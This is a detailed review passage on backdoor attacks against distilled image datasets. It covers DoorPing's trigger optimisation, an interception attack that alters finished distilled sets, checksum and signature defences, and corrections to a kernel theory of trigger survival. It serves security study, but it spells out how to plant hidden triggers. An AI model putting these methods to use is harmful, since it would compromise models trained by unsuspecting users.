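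A trigger that the attacker optimises only once would have this advantage only at first. It produces the strong response in one particular network, but the next round begins with a new network with different random weights. The old trigger may be little more than an arbitrary patch to that network, and the distillation algorithm keeps adjusting the synthetic pixels to fit the other 99% of the source data. If the attacker updates the trigger every round, the poisoned images also strongly influence each adjustment. Liu and colleagues state that with a one-time trigger the ASR "plunges after several epochs", but they give no figures for that comparison.

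Another result from Liu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this account. They saved the triggers from different rounds and tested them all on a model trained on the finished distilled set. With DD, AlexNet and CIFAR-10, triggers from the tenth round had an ASR of 1.000 on a model trained on the images from round 400, even though the source images had contained newer versions of the trigger for 390 rounds. They conclude that the distilled images contain information about the whole series of triggers. The triggers may instead resemble one another, since each search starts from the pixels that the previous one produced. In that case, the attack may need fewer trigger updates than it uses. Freezing the trigger at round ten and continuing the distillation would help to settle the question. The saved triggers varied in strength, and one used in the tests of defences had an ASR of about 0.77.

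The final trigger also has to work on a network that the attacker never sees. The user trains a new model from random weights, so the neuron the attacker chose does not exist in it. The new model must learn to respond to the trigger from the synthetic images. The low ASR of the clean models supports this, because a trigger that worked on any network would have worked on them too.

### Results in sixteen settings

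Liu and colleagues tested DoorPing in the same sixteen settings as NaiveAttack, again with ten images per class and ten runs per setting. Each cell gives the mean ASR followed by the mean CTA.

| Algorithm and network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD, AlexNet | 1.000 / 0.868 | 0.999 / 0.635 | 0.999 / 0.438 | 0.970 / 0.759 |
| DD, ConvNet | 1.000 / 0.804 | 1.000 / 0.476 | 1.000 / 0.371 | 1.000 / 0.375 |
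| DC, AlexNet | 1.000 / 0.751 | 1.000 / 0.364 | 0.811 / 0.317 | 0.693 / 0.419 |
| DC, ConvNet | 1.000 / 0.734 | 1.000 / 0.308 | 0.981 / 0.331 | 1.000 / 0.203 |

The ASR was at least 0.970 in fourteen of the sixteen settings. NaiveAttack, with a patch of the same size on the same share of images, did not exceed 0.8 in any of them. The two weaker results, both from DC with AlexNet, varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.146 on STL10 and 0.177 on SVHN. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trigger may need more rounds of optimisation in those two settings.

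The backdoor had little effect on accuracy. With DD, AlexNet and CIFAR-10, the CTA was 0.635, compared with 0.649 for the clean model. On SVHN with DC and AlexNet, the backdoored models were slightly more accurate than the clean ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.894). However, some of the distilled sets were poor to begin with. A CTA of 0.203 on ten digits is only twice the chance level, and few users would keep such a model.

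DoorPing also worked on CIFAR-100, where its ASR exceeded 0.900 in all four combinations of algorithm and network. With DD, the CTA fell from 0.385 to 0.373 for AlexNet and from 0.215 to 0.205 for ConvNet. Liu and colleagues had to halve the set to five images per class for DD because the graphics card ran out of memory.

#### How visible the trigger is

Someone might notice the attack in the distilled images or in the triggered test inputs. Liu and colleagues compared samples of clean and backdoored distilled images by eye and could not recognise the trigger. Yang and colleagues disagree in their paper on InkDrop. They discuss DoorPing among earlier attacks on distilled data, which they argue leave unnatural patterns in the synthetic images and visible marks on the test inputs. The criticism about test inputs is easier to accept, because the four optimised pixels in a corner replace what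 was there, and a person who enlarges the picture can see them.

Liu and colleagues also tried a fainter trigger. They took a random test image from the target class and altered it in every round to bring the chosen neuron's output to 100 while keeping the image close to black, because adding a nearly black image to a photograph changes it very little. This version beat NaiveAttack in most settings without lowering the CTA, but it never did better than the visible patch.

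### Smaller sets, less source data and more neurons

One image per class is too few for DoorPing under DC. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was 0.268 with AlexNet and 0.225 with ConvNet, hardly better than NaiveAttack's 0.214 and 0.222. On the other three datasets it was between 0.091 and 0.284. The size of the set cannot be the only reason, because DoorPing under DD reached at least 0.997 on all four datasets with one image per class. Liu and colleagues think that a single image cannot reproduce the varied gradients of a whole class. The accuracy figures are consistent with this explanation. With one image per class and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the CTA was 0.234 for DC and 0.633 for DD, so the DC images were also poor training data for the ordinary classification task. With fifty images per class, DoorPing's ASR was at least 0.861 everywhere.

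The attack also needs enough source data. When Liu and colleagues distilled only a fifth of STL10 with DD and AlexNet, the ASR dropped to 0.235, apparently for DoorPing. STL10 has 13,000 labelled images, including test images, so a poisoning ratio of 0.01 left at most 26 images with the trigger. With DC and AlexNet on the same dataset, the ASR rose above 0.811 once they used more than two fifths of the data. The CTA went only from 0.305 to 0.319 over the whole range, so the ordinary task needed far less data than the backdoor.

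Raising the poisoning ratio to 0.5 brought the ASR to 1.000 in the two weak settings, STL10 and SVHN with DC and AlexNet. It also reduced accuracy somewhat. With DC and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, for example, the CTA fell from 0.364 to 0.325. Enlarging the trigger helped less consistently, and its effect on accuracy is disputed. On STL10, the ASR rose from 0.811 with four pixels to 0.984 with sixteen. On SVHN, it fell from 0.693 with four pixels to 0.633 with nine, then rose to 0.805 with sixteen. The dip may be chance, since the standard deviation with nine pixels was 0.303.

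Targeting more than two neurons made the attack less effective. With DD, AlexNet and CIFAR-10, the ASR was 0.999 for one neuron, 1.000 for two, 0.665 for five and 0.440 for ten. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the additional neurons' weaker connections to the rest of the network, which make exciting them less effective. The time per round also rose from 15 to 602 seconds, which increases the total for DD's 400 rounds from 100 minutes to 67 hours.

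Even with one neuron, DoorPing searches for a new trigger for up to 10,000 steps in every round. Chung and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both criticise it for this heavy computation and for lacking a theory of when its trigger survives distillation. The computation would do little to deter a malicious provider on the small datasets in these experiments, where the work could be finished in an afternoon. It would matter more for large datasets, where distillation is already slow.

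The experiments leave that case open, since they cover only small images in at most 100 classes. Liu and colleagues also note that neither DD nor DC works with distillation networks that contain batch normalisation, a very common type of layer that standardises the signals inside a network. The attacker therefore cannot use many current architectures for distillation.

### When the user trains a different network

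The main results assume that the user trains the same architecture the attacker used. Liu and colleagues dropped this assumption by training AlexNet, ConvNet and VGG11 on sets distilled with either AlexNet or ConvNet. The table shows the mean ASR for the sets they made with DC.

| Distilled with | User trains | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | AlexNet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
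| ConvNet | VGG11 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AlexNet | ConvNet | 0.235 | 0.108 | 0.017 | 0.321 |
| AlexNet | VGG11 | 0.349 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The backdoor in sets distilled with ConvNet carried over to both other networks every time. In sets distilled with AlexNet, it carried over in three cases out of eight, all with VGG11. A ConvNet trained on the AlexNet images for CIFAR-10 had a CTA of 0.287, close to the 0.308 it reached on images distilled with ConvNet, but its ASR was about the same as a clean model's. VGG11 learned the backdoor perfectly from the same images, so poor image quality does not explain the failures. As with SneakDoor, one network can learn a backdoor from a distilled set when another does not, so a clean test result on one model does not show that the set is safe for others.

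Transfer was much worse with DD. The ASR exceeded 0.5 in only two of sixteen combinations, and the ordinary task failed as well, with a CTA never above 0.342 and often near 0.1. Some of the apparent successes are probably accidents. VGG11, trained on the CIFAR-10 images that DD had distilled with ConvNet, had a CTA of 0.104 and an ASR of 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.400. Two runs with an ASR of 1 and eight with an ASR of 0 would give exactly that mean and standard deviation. The likely cause is that some models give every image the same label, which is also behind some of SneakDoor's extreme results.

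Liu and colleagues argue that the difference arises because DD stores information specific to one network, whereas DC learns the distribution of the source data, including the trigger. This fits the contrast between the two algorithms but not the one within DC, whose sets transferred when distilled on ConvNet but often failed to when distilled on AlexNet. DD's poor transfer offers little protection in practice, because a user who trains a different network on a DD set gets a model too inaccurate to use.

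### A rerun with complete successes and complete failures

Chung and colleagues ran DoorPing again to compare it with their own triggers. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class they report a mean ASR of 80%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. A reader might take this to mean that the trigger usually works on about four images in five. The standard deviation points to something else. Suppose that eight runs out of ten had an ASR of 100% and two had an ASR of 0%:

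mean = (8 × 100 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 80

variance = (8 × 20² + 2 × 80²) / 10 = (3,200 + 12,800) / 10 = 1,600

standard deviation = √1,600 = 40

These match the reported figures exactly, and a mixture of partial successes could not have produced them. When results between 0 and 100 have a mean of 80, their variance can be at most 80 × (100 − 80) = 1,600, and it reaches that limit only if every result is either 0 or 100.

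The argument depends on whether Chung and colleagues compute a standard deviation by dividing by the number of runs or by one less. Their other results show that they divide by the number of runs. For experiments they ran three times, they repeatedly report a mean of 66.67 with a standard deviation of 47.14. Two runs at 100 and one at 0 give 47.14 if the divisor is three and 57.74 if it is two.

The same pattern holds throughout their tests of DoorPing, which also cover GTSRB, a collection of photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes.

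| Dataset | Images per class | Mean ASR (%) | Standard deviation | Runs at 100% if there were ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 80 | 40.00 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 70 | 45.83 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 90 | 30.00 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 70 | 45.83 | 7 |
| GTSRB | 10 | 90 | 30.00 | 9 |
| GTSRB | 20 | 80 | 40.00 | 8 |
| GTSRB | 30 | 100 | 0.00 | 10 |

Chung and colleagues do not state the number of runs, but if every run scored 0 or 100, means of 70 and 90 require a multiple of ten runs. If each row averages ten runs, DoorPing succeeded completely in 58 of 70 runs and failed completely in the other 12. Larger distilled sets did not make DoorPing more reliable on CIFAR-10.

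An ASR of exactly zero suggests that the trigger had a strong effect but pushed the images towards some class other than the target. If the trigger had had no effect, the CIFAR-10 models in the rerun would still have put some triggered images in the target class by mistake, since they misclassified more than 60% of clean images. DoorPing could produce such a trigger because it optimises for a neuron's response, regardless of which class that neuron's activation makes more likely.

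With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, the CTA averaged 36.35% with a standard deviation of only 0.42 points, so the models from failed runs were about as accurate as the others.

These results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose ASR had a standard deviation of 0.000 in thirteen of the sixteen main settings. If DoorPing fails in one run out of five, the probability of ten successes in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That could happen in one setting but not in thirteen, so the two groups must have done something differently. The rerun's CTA is closest to the 0.364 that Liu and colleagues report for DC with AlexNet, where they saw no failures. Their repeats may also have been less independent than their description suggests. On STL10 with DC and ConvNet, the ASR was 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.000, and ten separate distillations are unlikely to all give the same value below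 1.

The rerun does not show whether the randomness comes from the distillation or from the user's own training, which affects how much the unreliability would hinder a real attacker. If it comes from the distillation, a provider can train a model on each finished set, test it with the trigger and sell only a set that works. If it comes from the user's training, the provider cannot know whether a particular customer's model will have the backdoor.

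## Experiments that alter a finished distilled set

An attacker can plant a strong backdoor in a distilled set that someone else has already made, without any real images and without knowing which algorithm produced the set. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on small image datasets in *Poisoned Distillation*, first posted as *Dark Distillation* (2025). They are a different group from the one behind SneakDoor and InkDrop. In most of their tests, the attack success rate was close to 1. Models trained on the altered sets were also less accurate, sometimes by enough for an attentive user to notice.

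### Who would poison a distilled set

Yang, Yan and colleagues object that earlier attacks, including DoorPing, require a malicious dataset owner. They argue that owners have little reason to compromise their own data, and that outsiders can rarely reach the source data or the distillation process because owners protect both. They think an attacker is more likely to intercept a clean distilled set on its way to users, alter it and pass it on. Distilled sets are small and have a reputation for being secure and protecting privacy, so they are well suited to storage on many small devices, and each device gives an attacker another place to tamper with a copy.

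In this argument, the owner and the distiller are the same person. Liu and colleagues had separated them, since their victim is a customer who hands over his own data to be distilled. A dishonest service that returns a poisoned set damages nothing of its own. Even an owner who distils and sells his own data keeps the clean original, since only the customer's copy contains the backdoor. He mainly risks his reputation, which does not deter someone who publishes under a throwaway account.

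In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker of that kind. He builds a malicious distilled set from data he has collected or produced, uploads it to an open platform and waits for users to train on it. The attack is model hijacking rather than a backdoor. It has no trigger, and the user's model learns the attacker's chosen task as well as the user's. The attacker still has the same control as a dishonest provider, but he needs neither a paying customer nor a way to intercept anything.

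Both sides base their arguments on what is plausible. Liu and colleagues expected companies to offer distillation as a service, and Yang, Yan and colleagues cite no case of an intercepted set. The two threats can also coexist.

### How the attack works

The interceptor's main difficulty is that he has no real photographs, but the backdoor must respond to a trigger on them. He therefore extracts substitutes from a model.

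He first trains a network, ConvNet by default, on the clean distilled set. He then fixes the network's weights and starts from an image of random noise. For a class c, he adjusts the pixels to reduce

L_re = −log p_c(x̂)

where p_c(x̂) is the probability that the network gives to class c for the image x̂. If the network initially gives the noise a 10% chance of being a plane, the loss is 2.30. At 99% it is 0.01. The finished image need not look like a plane to a person, as long as it produces a plane's features inside the network. Yang, Yan and colleagues call these images conceptual archetypes and make five for each class.

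They support this step with a plot in which the archetypes' features lie close to those of real handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Such plots reduce many dimensions to two, and digits are much simpler than photographs. The high ASR on real CIFAR-10 photographs is better evidence that the archetypes are adequate substitutes. The main experiments don't show that the archetypes are necessary, because none uses the distilled images instead.

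The attacker next stamps the trigger, a block of pixels in the bottom right corner, on every archetype. The archetypes never enter the distilled set. He uses them only to measure the backdoor while he adjusts the distilled images to reduce a hybrid loss:

L_hybrid = α·L_BA + (1 − α)·L_tr, with α = 0.5

L_BA = −log p_target(x̂′)

L_tr = the average over the network's weights of (g_S − g_Ŝ)²

Here x̂′ is an archetype with the trigger, S is the clean distilled set, Ŝ is the altered set, and g is the gradient that each set produces.

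L_BA preserves the link between the trigger and the target class. It is small when the attacker's network assigns the triggered archetypes to the target class. The formula for L_BA does not include the distilled images, so they can affect its value only through the weights of a network trained on them, much as in DD. The published equations do not show this training step explicitly.

L_tr preserves performance on the ordinary task. It is small when a training step on the altered images would change the network in the same way as a step on the clean ones. DC uses a similar idea, but with the source data in place of the clean distilled set. After each round, the attacker trains the network further on the clean set, and so compares gradients at successive points in normal training.

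The two terms conflict. If the gradients matched exactly at every step, a model trained on the altered set would be identical to a clean one, so it would have no backdoor. The weight α sets the balance between the terms. When Yang, Yan and colleagues raised α on a CIFAR-10 set with one image per class, the ASR stayed high and accuracy fell further.

### High success rates and a variable loss of accuracy

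Yang, Yan and colleagues tested sets distilled from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. They used four distillation methods: DC, distribution matching, DSA (a version of DC that applies the same random image changes to real and synthetic data) and MTT, the original form of trajectory matching. They repeated each test with ten random seeds. The table shows the averages for users who trained ConvNet, the attacker's own network, for 100 epochs (passes through the set).

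| Source data | Method | Images per class | CTA, clean set | CTA, altered set | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DC | 1 | 0.278 | 0.258 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | DC | 10 | 0.426 | 0.359 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | DSA | 10 | 0.442 | 0.348 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | MTT | 10 | 0.517 | 0.378 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distribution matching | 50 | 0.542 | 0.353 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100 | DC | 1 | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.998 |
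| CIFAR-100 | DSA | 10 | 0.233 | 0.084 | 0.419 |
| MNIST | DC | 50 | 0.977 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DC | 50 | 0.794 | 0.695 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | DC | 1 | 0.306 | 0.295 | 1.000 |

A finished distilled set can carry a strong backdoor if the attacker optimises its pixels for that purpose. Ordinary poisoning was much less effective. Liu and colleagues stamped a trigger on one finished image in 100 and reached an ASR of only 0.152. Their use of DD instead of DC is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

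Yang, Yan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as acceptable. That is fair for the sets in the table with one image per class, where accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. It is harder to accept the 18.9-point loss for distribution matching, or the result for DSA on CIFAR-100, where the model lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy and the trigger failed more than half the time.

The attack lowered accuracy more on the better clean CIFAR-10 sets. The four larger sets gave accuracies from 0.426 to 0.542 before the attack and from 0.348 to 0.378 after it, so the alteration removed most of the advantage of the better methods. On MNIST with DC, going from ten to fifty images per class raised the accuracy of the clean set from 0.957 to 0.977 but lowered that of the altered set from 0.904 to 0.893. One possible reason is that the attacker compares gradients over only ten rounds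 of training, which may not capture what a model learns from a rich set later in training.

Such losses of accuracy are a greater risk for an interceptor than for a dishonest provider. The honest owner may have published the set's expected accuracy, and a user who expects 0.54 and gets 0.35 has a reason to investigate. A dishonest provider can publish the poisoned set's accuracy instead. Access to the source data also seems to reduce the accuracy lost to a backdoor. With distribution matching, ConvNet and fifty CIFAR-10 images per class, SneakDoor's CTA was within a point of NaiveAttack's, although the two groups' training schedules differed.

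#### Under a minute for ten images

The abstract of *Poisoned Distillation* puts the attack at under one minute without qualification, where *Dark Distillation* had added "in certain cases". The measured case was a CIFAR-10 set of ten images. On one consumer graphics card, each archetype took 0.53 seconds and each of the ten rounds of updates took 1.5 seconds:

0.53 × 5 × 10 + 1.5 × 10 = 41.5 seconds

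This total excludes the initial training of the attacker's network. With 20 archetypes per class, it rose to about 126 seconds, with no gain in ASR or accuracy. At the same speed, the archetypes alone would take more than four minutes for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. That is still very little time compared with DoorPing, and an attacker who republishes a set does not need to finish within a minute.

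#### Where the attack was weakest

The backdoor often carried over when the user trained a different network. The most convincing results come from Fashion-MNIST with DSA and ten images per class, because those models were accurate enough to use. VGG11, ResNet18 and ResNet34 trained on the altered set had CTAs of 0.699, 0.600 and 0.622, and all three had an ASR of 1.000. Training on the clean set had given CTAs 9 to 14 points higher.

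AlexNet was much less susceptible. After 100 epochs its ASR was 0.806 or lower in 13 of 14 combinations of dataset, method and set size. Some of these averages combine complete successes and complete failures, as in the rerun of DoorPing. On CIFAR-10 with MTT and one image per class, *Dark Distillation* reports a mean ASR of 70.29% for AlexNet after 50 epochs, with a standard deviation of 45.39 points. The largest possible standard deviation for that mean is about 45.7 points, so roughly seven runs in ten must have succeeded almost completely while the others failed. The models' accuracy was 11.3%, barely above chance, and some of them may have given the target label to nearly every image, with or without the trigger. The ASR of models trained on the clean sets would have helped to settle this, but Yang, Yan and colleagues don't report it.

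The ASR was lowest on CIFAR-100. With DC and one image per class, it was 0.000 for both AlexNet and ResNet18. Neither network had learned the ordinary task, since even the clean set gave them an accuracy of only 0.017, compared with 0.010 for guessing. With DSA and ten images per class, longer training weakened the backdoor in several networks. For example, VGG11's ASR fell from 0.962 after 50 epochs to 0.602 after 100.

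The attacker's choice of network also affected the results. With ConvNet, the attacker reached an ASR of 1.000 on the CIFAR-10 sets with ten images per class from DC, DSA and MTT. The table shows the results for other networks.

| Attacker's network | DC | DSA | MTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.230 | 0.214 | 0.183 |
| VGG11 | 0.689 | 0.498 | 0.772 |
| VGG16 | 0.567 | 0.180 | 0.738 |

Yang, Yan and colleagues conclude that the attack "remains highly effective across various model architectures", but these numbers do not support that conclusion. ConvNet is the usual network for distilling with these methods, and ConvNet may work best for the attacker because the distilled images suit it. If so, an attacker who knows nothing about the distillation still benefits from guessing the network correctly.

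The newest of the four distillation methods dates from 2022, and none of the tests used images larger than 32 by 32 pixels. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about SRe2L and its successors, generative methods, or sets with soft labels. Shi and colleagues come closer to current practice by assembling synthetic images from patches, attaching soft labels and then matching training trajectories. They report that fifty images per class are enough for their hijacking attack. However, their attacker chooses the source images, so the result does not show that someone who intercepts a finished set could do the same.

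### What checksums and signatures would catch

Yang, Yan and colleagues compare clean and altered images side by side and find the differences hard to notice without the originals. A user can detect changes without the originals by using a checksum, a short string that a hash function computes from a file. The publisher computes the checksum of the original file, and the user repeats the calculation after downloading. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the two strings will differ. *Dark Distillation* leaves defences to future work, but this long-established check applies directly to its attacker.

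A checksum works only if the user gets the correct one. An interceptor who controls the download page can replace the checksum along with the file. A digital signature avoids this problem because the publisher creates it with a secret key and the user verifies it with the matching public key. This requires that the user already has the right public key and that the publisher keeps the secret key safe. Neither check stops an attacker who republishes the altered set under their own name, perhaps as an improved version, to users who don't know the original publisher.

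Both checks would pass even if the provider were dishonest, because he could poison the set before signing it. The signature would still correctly confirm that the customer received exactly what the provider sent, and it would make it hard for the provider to deny having supplied the set. To verify the distillation itself, the customer would need the source data, the code and the random seeds, and would have to repeat the whole computation he was paying the provider to do.

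A check on the finished set also misses poison that a contributor added to the source data, even when the distiller is honest. Checksums on the source collection would reveal images swapped after the distiller reviewed them, but not images that were malicious when they arrived. Signed records of who supplied each image would help investigators trace a backdoor once they had found it, but would not show whether an image was poisoned.

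*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar problem in model compression, where a small student network learns to copy a trusted teacher's outputs on a set of images. The attacker adds images that carry a trigger and have been altered so that the clean teacher assigns them to the attacker's target class. The student learned the backdoor while the teacher remained unaffected, and the attack still worked when 10% of the images were poisoned. The paper concludes that users must check the integrity and origin of the data even if they trust the teacher. The same reasoning applies to a distilled set from a trusted publisher, because the publisher's signature does not guarantee that everyone who supplied the images was honest.

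## Kernel theory of why a trigger survives compression

The dilution hypothesis suggests why a small white patch tends to disappear during distillation, but it gives no way to calculate which triggers will survive. Chung and colleagues proposed a calculation for KIP that divides the error of a backdoored model into three parts, each of which an attacker can try to reduce by changing the trigger. They used this division to derive two triggers, simple-trigger and relax-trigger. The published mathematics contains several mistakes, and one of the three theorems is false as stated. The attack built on that theorem is still justified after the correction, because the quantity it minimises is a valid upper bound on the error.

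### From a nested search to one formula

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. It must be symmetric, and the matrix of similarities among any finite set of inputs must have no negative eigenvalues. These conditions ensure that each similarity is the inner product of two feature vectors, one for each input. One common kernel equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between two images grows.

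Kernel ridge regression looks for a function that fits N training labels with small squared errors, and adds a penalty of strength λ for complicated functions. The search covers infinitely many functions, but a result called the representer theorem shows that the best one is always a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i)

For squared error, the weights also have an exact formula, which gives

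f(x) = k(x, X)[k(X, X) + NλI]⁻¹Y

X holds the training inputs and Y their labels, k(x, X) lists the similarities between a new input x and every training input, k(X, X) is the table of similarities among the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the only training image has label 1, its similarity to itself is 1, and λ is 0.1. A new image with a similarity of 0.8 to it gets the output 0.8 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.73. With ten classes there are ten such functions, and the model picks the class with the highest output.

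The same formula describes a model trained on a synthetic set S, with the synthetic images X_S and labels Y_S in place of the originals. Distillation becomes

S* = argmin_S (1/N) Σ_t ‖f_S(x_t) − y_t‖²

where the sum runs over the source data. This is the single-level problem that makes KIP easier to analyse than DD, although the search for the best pixels still takes many steps. *Generalized Kernel Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes another benefit. When gradients have to travel backwards through many training steps, they can explode or vanish and make the distillation unstable. The formula removes those steps.

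Chung and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network in their experiments. Their theory applies to any kernel and does not address how to choose one.

### Conflict, projection and generalisation

Suppose the source data contains N_A clean images and N_B triggered images, with N = N_A + N_B. Let f_AB be the model that kernel ridge regression produces from all N images without distillation.

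The conflict loss is the average squared error of f_AB on its own training data. It is high when similar inputs carry different labels. Chung and colleagues give an extreme example in which dogs are labeled 0 and cats 1 in the clean data, and the labels are reversed in the malicious data. No model of any size can do well on both.

The projection loss measures how much is lost in compression. It is the smallest average squared difference between f_AB and any model trained on a synthetic set of the permitted size. The paper compares this to summarizing a 10,000-word article in a 100-word abstract, which loses little only if the article makes a simple point.

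Both losses concern the source images. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on new images and on the source images. Chung and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as the gap between the dataset and the distribution it came from.

The published result combines these quantities. For either the clean or the triggered data, with n source images of that kind,

error on new images ≤ (N/n) × (projection loss + conflict loss) + generalisation gap

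The factor N/n is needed because the two losses are averages over all source images, and in the worst case the whole error could fall on just the clean images or just the triggered ones. If an attacker adds 500 triggered images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 clean ones, the factor is 1.01 for clean data and 101 for triggered data, so the limit on the backdoor's error is a hundred times looser than the limit on the clean-data error.

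This inequality is missing a factor of 2. The sum of the projection and conflict losses should be doubled, because (a + b)² can be as large as 2a² + 2b². The correction loosens the bound but does not change which quantities an attacker should reduce.

### The three theorems

#### Theorem 1: conflict loss

Write K for the similarity table k(X, X) of all the source images. The closed form gives the conflict loss exactly:

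L_conflict = (1/N) ‖Y − K[K + NλI]⁻¹Y‖²

Theorem 1 limits it by

L_conflict ≤ (1/N) (Tr(I − K[K + NλI]⁻¹))² ‖Y‖²

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The proof rewrites the labels in terms of the eigenvectors of K. In that form, the model's error is each component of the labels multiplied by a factor Nλ/(σ_i + Nλ), where σ_i is the matching eigenvalue. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, and the trace is their sum. Replacing each factor by the sum can only raise the total, which proves the theorem.

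The replacement makes the bound very loose for a large dataset. Since no factor exceeds 1, the conflict loss can never exceed ‖Y‖²/N, and Theorem 1 improves on this limit only if the factors sum to less than 1. With 50,500 images, that would require the model to fit almost every label exactly. To design a trigger, Chung and colleagues calculate the conflict loss itself instead of using the bound. The direct calculation is more precise and takes about the same amount of computation.

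#### Theorem 2: projection loss

The model f_AB is a weighted sum of one function k(·, x_i) for each source image. A lemma splits each of these functions into a part that the synthetic images can reproduce and a remainder:

r_i(x) = k(x, x_i) − k(x, X_S)k(X_S, X_S)⁻¹k(X_S, x_i)

This is like splitting a slanted stick into its shadow on the floor and its height above the floor. To prove the lemma, Chung and colleagues check that the remainder is at right angles to the function of every synthetic image. Theorem 2 then adds up the remainders:

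L_project ≤ (1/N) Σ_i min_{X_S} Σ_j |α_ij|² ‖r_i‖²

Here j runs over the classes, α_ij is the weight of source image i for class j, and ‖r_i‖² adds the squared remainder over all source images.

The theorem is false in this form because the minimum is inside the sum, which lets each source image have its own synthetic set. If the set chosen for image i contains that image, the remainder is zero. Since this works for every image, the right-hand side is always zero, and distillation would never lose anything. The proof goes wrong where it replaces the minimum of a sum with the sum of separate minima, which may be smaller.

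A correct version holds one synthetic set X_S fixed for all the images. The difference between f_AB and its best approximation on that set is a sum of N weighted remainders, and the square of such a sum is at most N times the sum of the squares. This N cancels the 1/N in front:

L_project ≤ Σ_i Σ_j |α_ij|² ‖r_i‖², for any one permitted X_S

The inequality holds because the projection loss is the lowest that any synthetic set can achieve, so a particular set cannot go below it even with the best possible labels. For kernel ridge regression, those labels have a formula, which Nguyen and colleagues use in Label Solve, a variant of KIP.

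*On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (2023) helps explain when a small projection loss is possible. It proves that small distilled sets with a limited loss exist for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs. The size of these sets grows almost in proportion to the source data's effective degrees of freedom, the sum of σ_i/(σ_i + Nλ), which roughly counts the independent patterns the model fits. The neural tangent kernel is generally not of this type, but the result supports the idea that a trigger needs few extra distilled samples if it adds few new patterns.

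Theorem 1 also gives no useful limit for datasets that distil well. The trace in the theorem equals N minus the effective degrees of freedom, so it falls below 1 only when nearly every source image counts as a separate pattern, and such data cannot be compressed much.

#### Theorem 3: generalisation gap

With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ 2R̂ + 3LΓ√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

R̂ is the empirical Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the permitted models can fit random noise. L limits how quickly the loss can change as an example changes, Γ is the largest distance between any two examples, and n is the number of examples.

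The proof adapts a textbook argument based on McDiarmid's inequality, which shows that a quantity is rarely far from its expected value if no single example can change it much. Here, swapping one example for another changes the average loss by at most LΓ/n. Chung and colleagues apply the inequality once to the gap and once to the complexity term. They then set R̂ aside because the usual limits on the kernel and model size also limit R̂, whatever the trigger looks like. This leaves Γ as the only part the attacker can influence.

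The limit is loose. For 500 triggered images and a probability of 95%, the second term is about 0.18 × L × Γ. Two CIFAR-10 images with brightness values from 0 to 1 can be up to √3,072 ≈ 55 apart, and with Γ = 55 the term is about 10 × L. A model that confidently picks one wrong class has a squared error of only 2, so the theorem is informative only if the loss changes very slowly between images.

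### A worked example with two images

An example with two source images, which does not come from Chung and colleagues, shows how the conflict and projection losses interact. A clean photograph of a dog has the label −1 ("not a plane"), and its triggered copy has the label +1 ("plane"). Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself and s to the other, and the total regularisation μ = Nλ is 0.1.

The closed form gives the outputs −(1 − s)/(1 − s + μ) for the clean image and +(1 − s)/(1 − s + μ) for the copy. Both miss their labels by μ/(1 − s + μ), so the conflict loss is

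(μ/(1 − s + μ))²

Suppose the distilled set can hold only one image, the clean dog. The part of the triggered copy that this image cannot represent is 1 − s². The table compares a faint trigger, which leaves the copy almost identical to the original, with a conspicuous one.

| Quantity | Faint trigger, s = 0.99 | Conspicuous trigger, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the triggered copy | 0.09 | 0.83 |
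| Conflict loss | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Part of the copy that the clean image cannot express | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Projection loss with the clean image alone | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Corrected Theorem 2 limit on that loss | 0.03 | 1.56 |

The two aims conflict. With the faint trigger, the model can barely give the two images different outputs, so compression loses almost nothing. With the conspicuous trigger, the full model learns both labels well, but compression to the single clean image does not preserve what the model learned. The dog image alone counts as 0.91 patterns, measured in effective degrees of freedom. Adding the faint copy raises the count to 1.04, and adding the conspicuous copy instead raises it to 1.77.

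The example also shows why the missing factor of 2 matters. At s = 0.99, any model built on the clean dog alone has an average squared error of at least 1.00 on the pair. The conflict and projection losses add up to 0.83, which is too low to be an upper bound on this error, but doubling the sum gives a valid bound of 1.67.

#### A way out of the dilemma

A second clean image can relieve the tension. Add a clean plane with the label +1, and suppose that it has a similarity of 0 to the dog and 0.8 to the triggered dog, whose similarity to the original is still 0.5. If the distilled set holds both clean images, the part of the triggered dog that they cannot express is

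1 − 0.5² − 0.8² = 0.11

This is down from 0.75. The conflict loss over the three source images is 0.04, so both losses are now low. The trigger achieves this by making the dog resemble the target class under the kernel.

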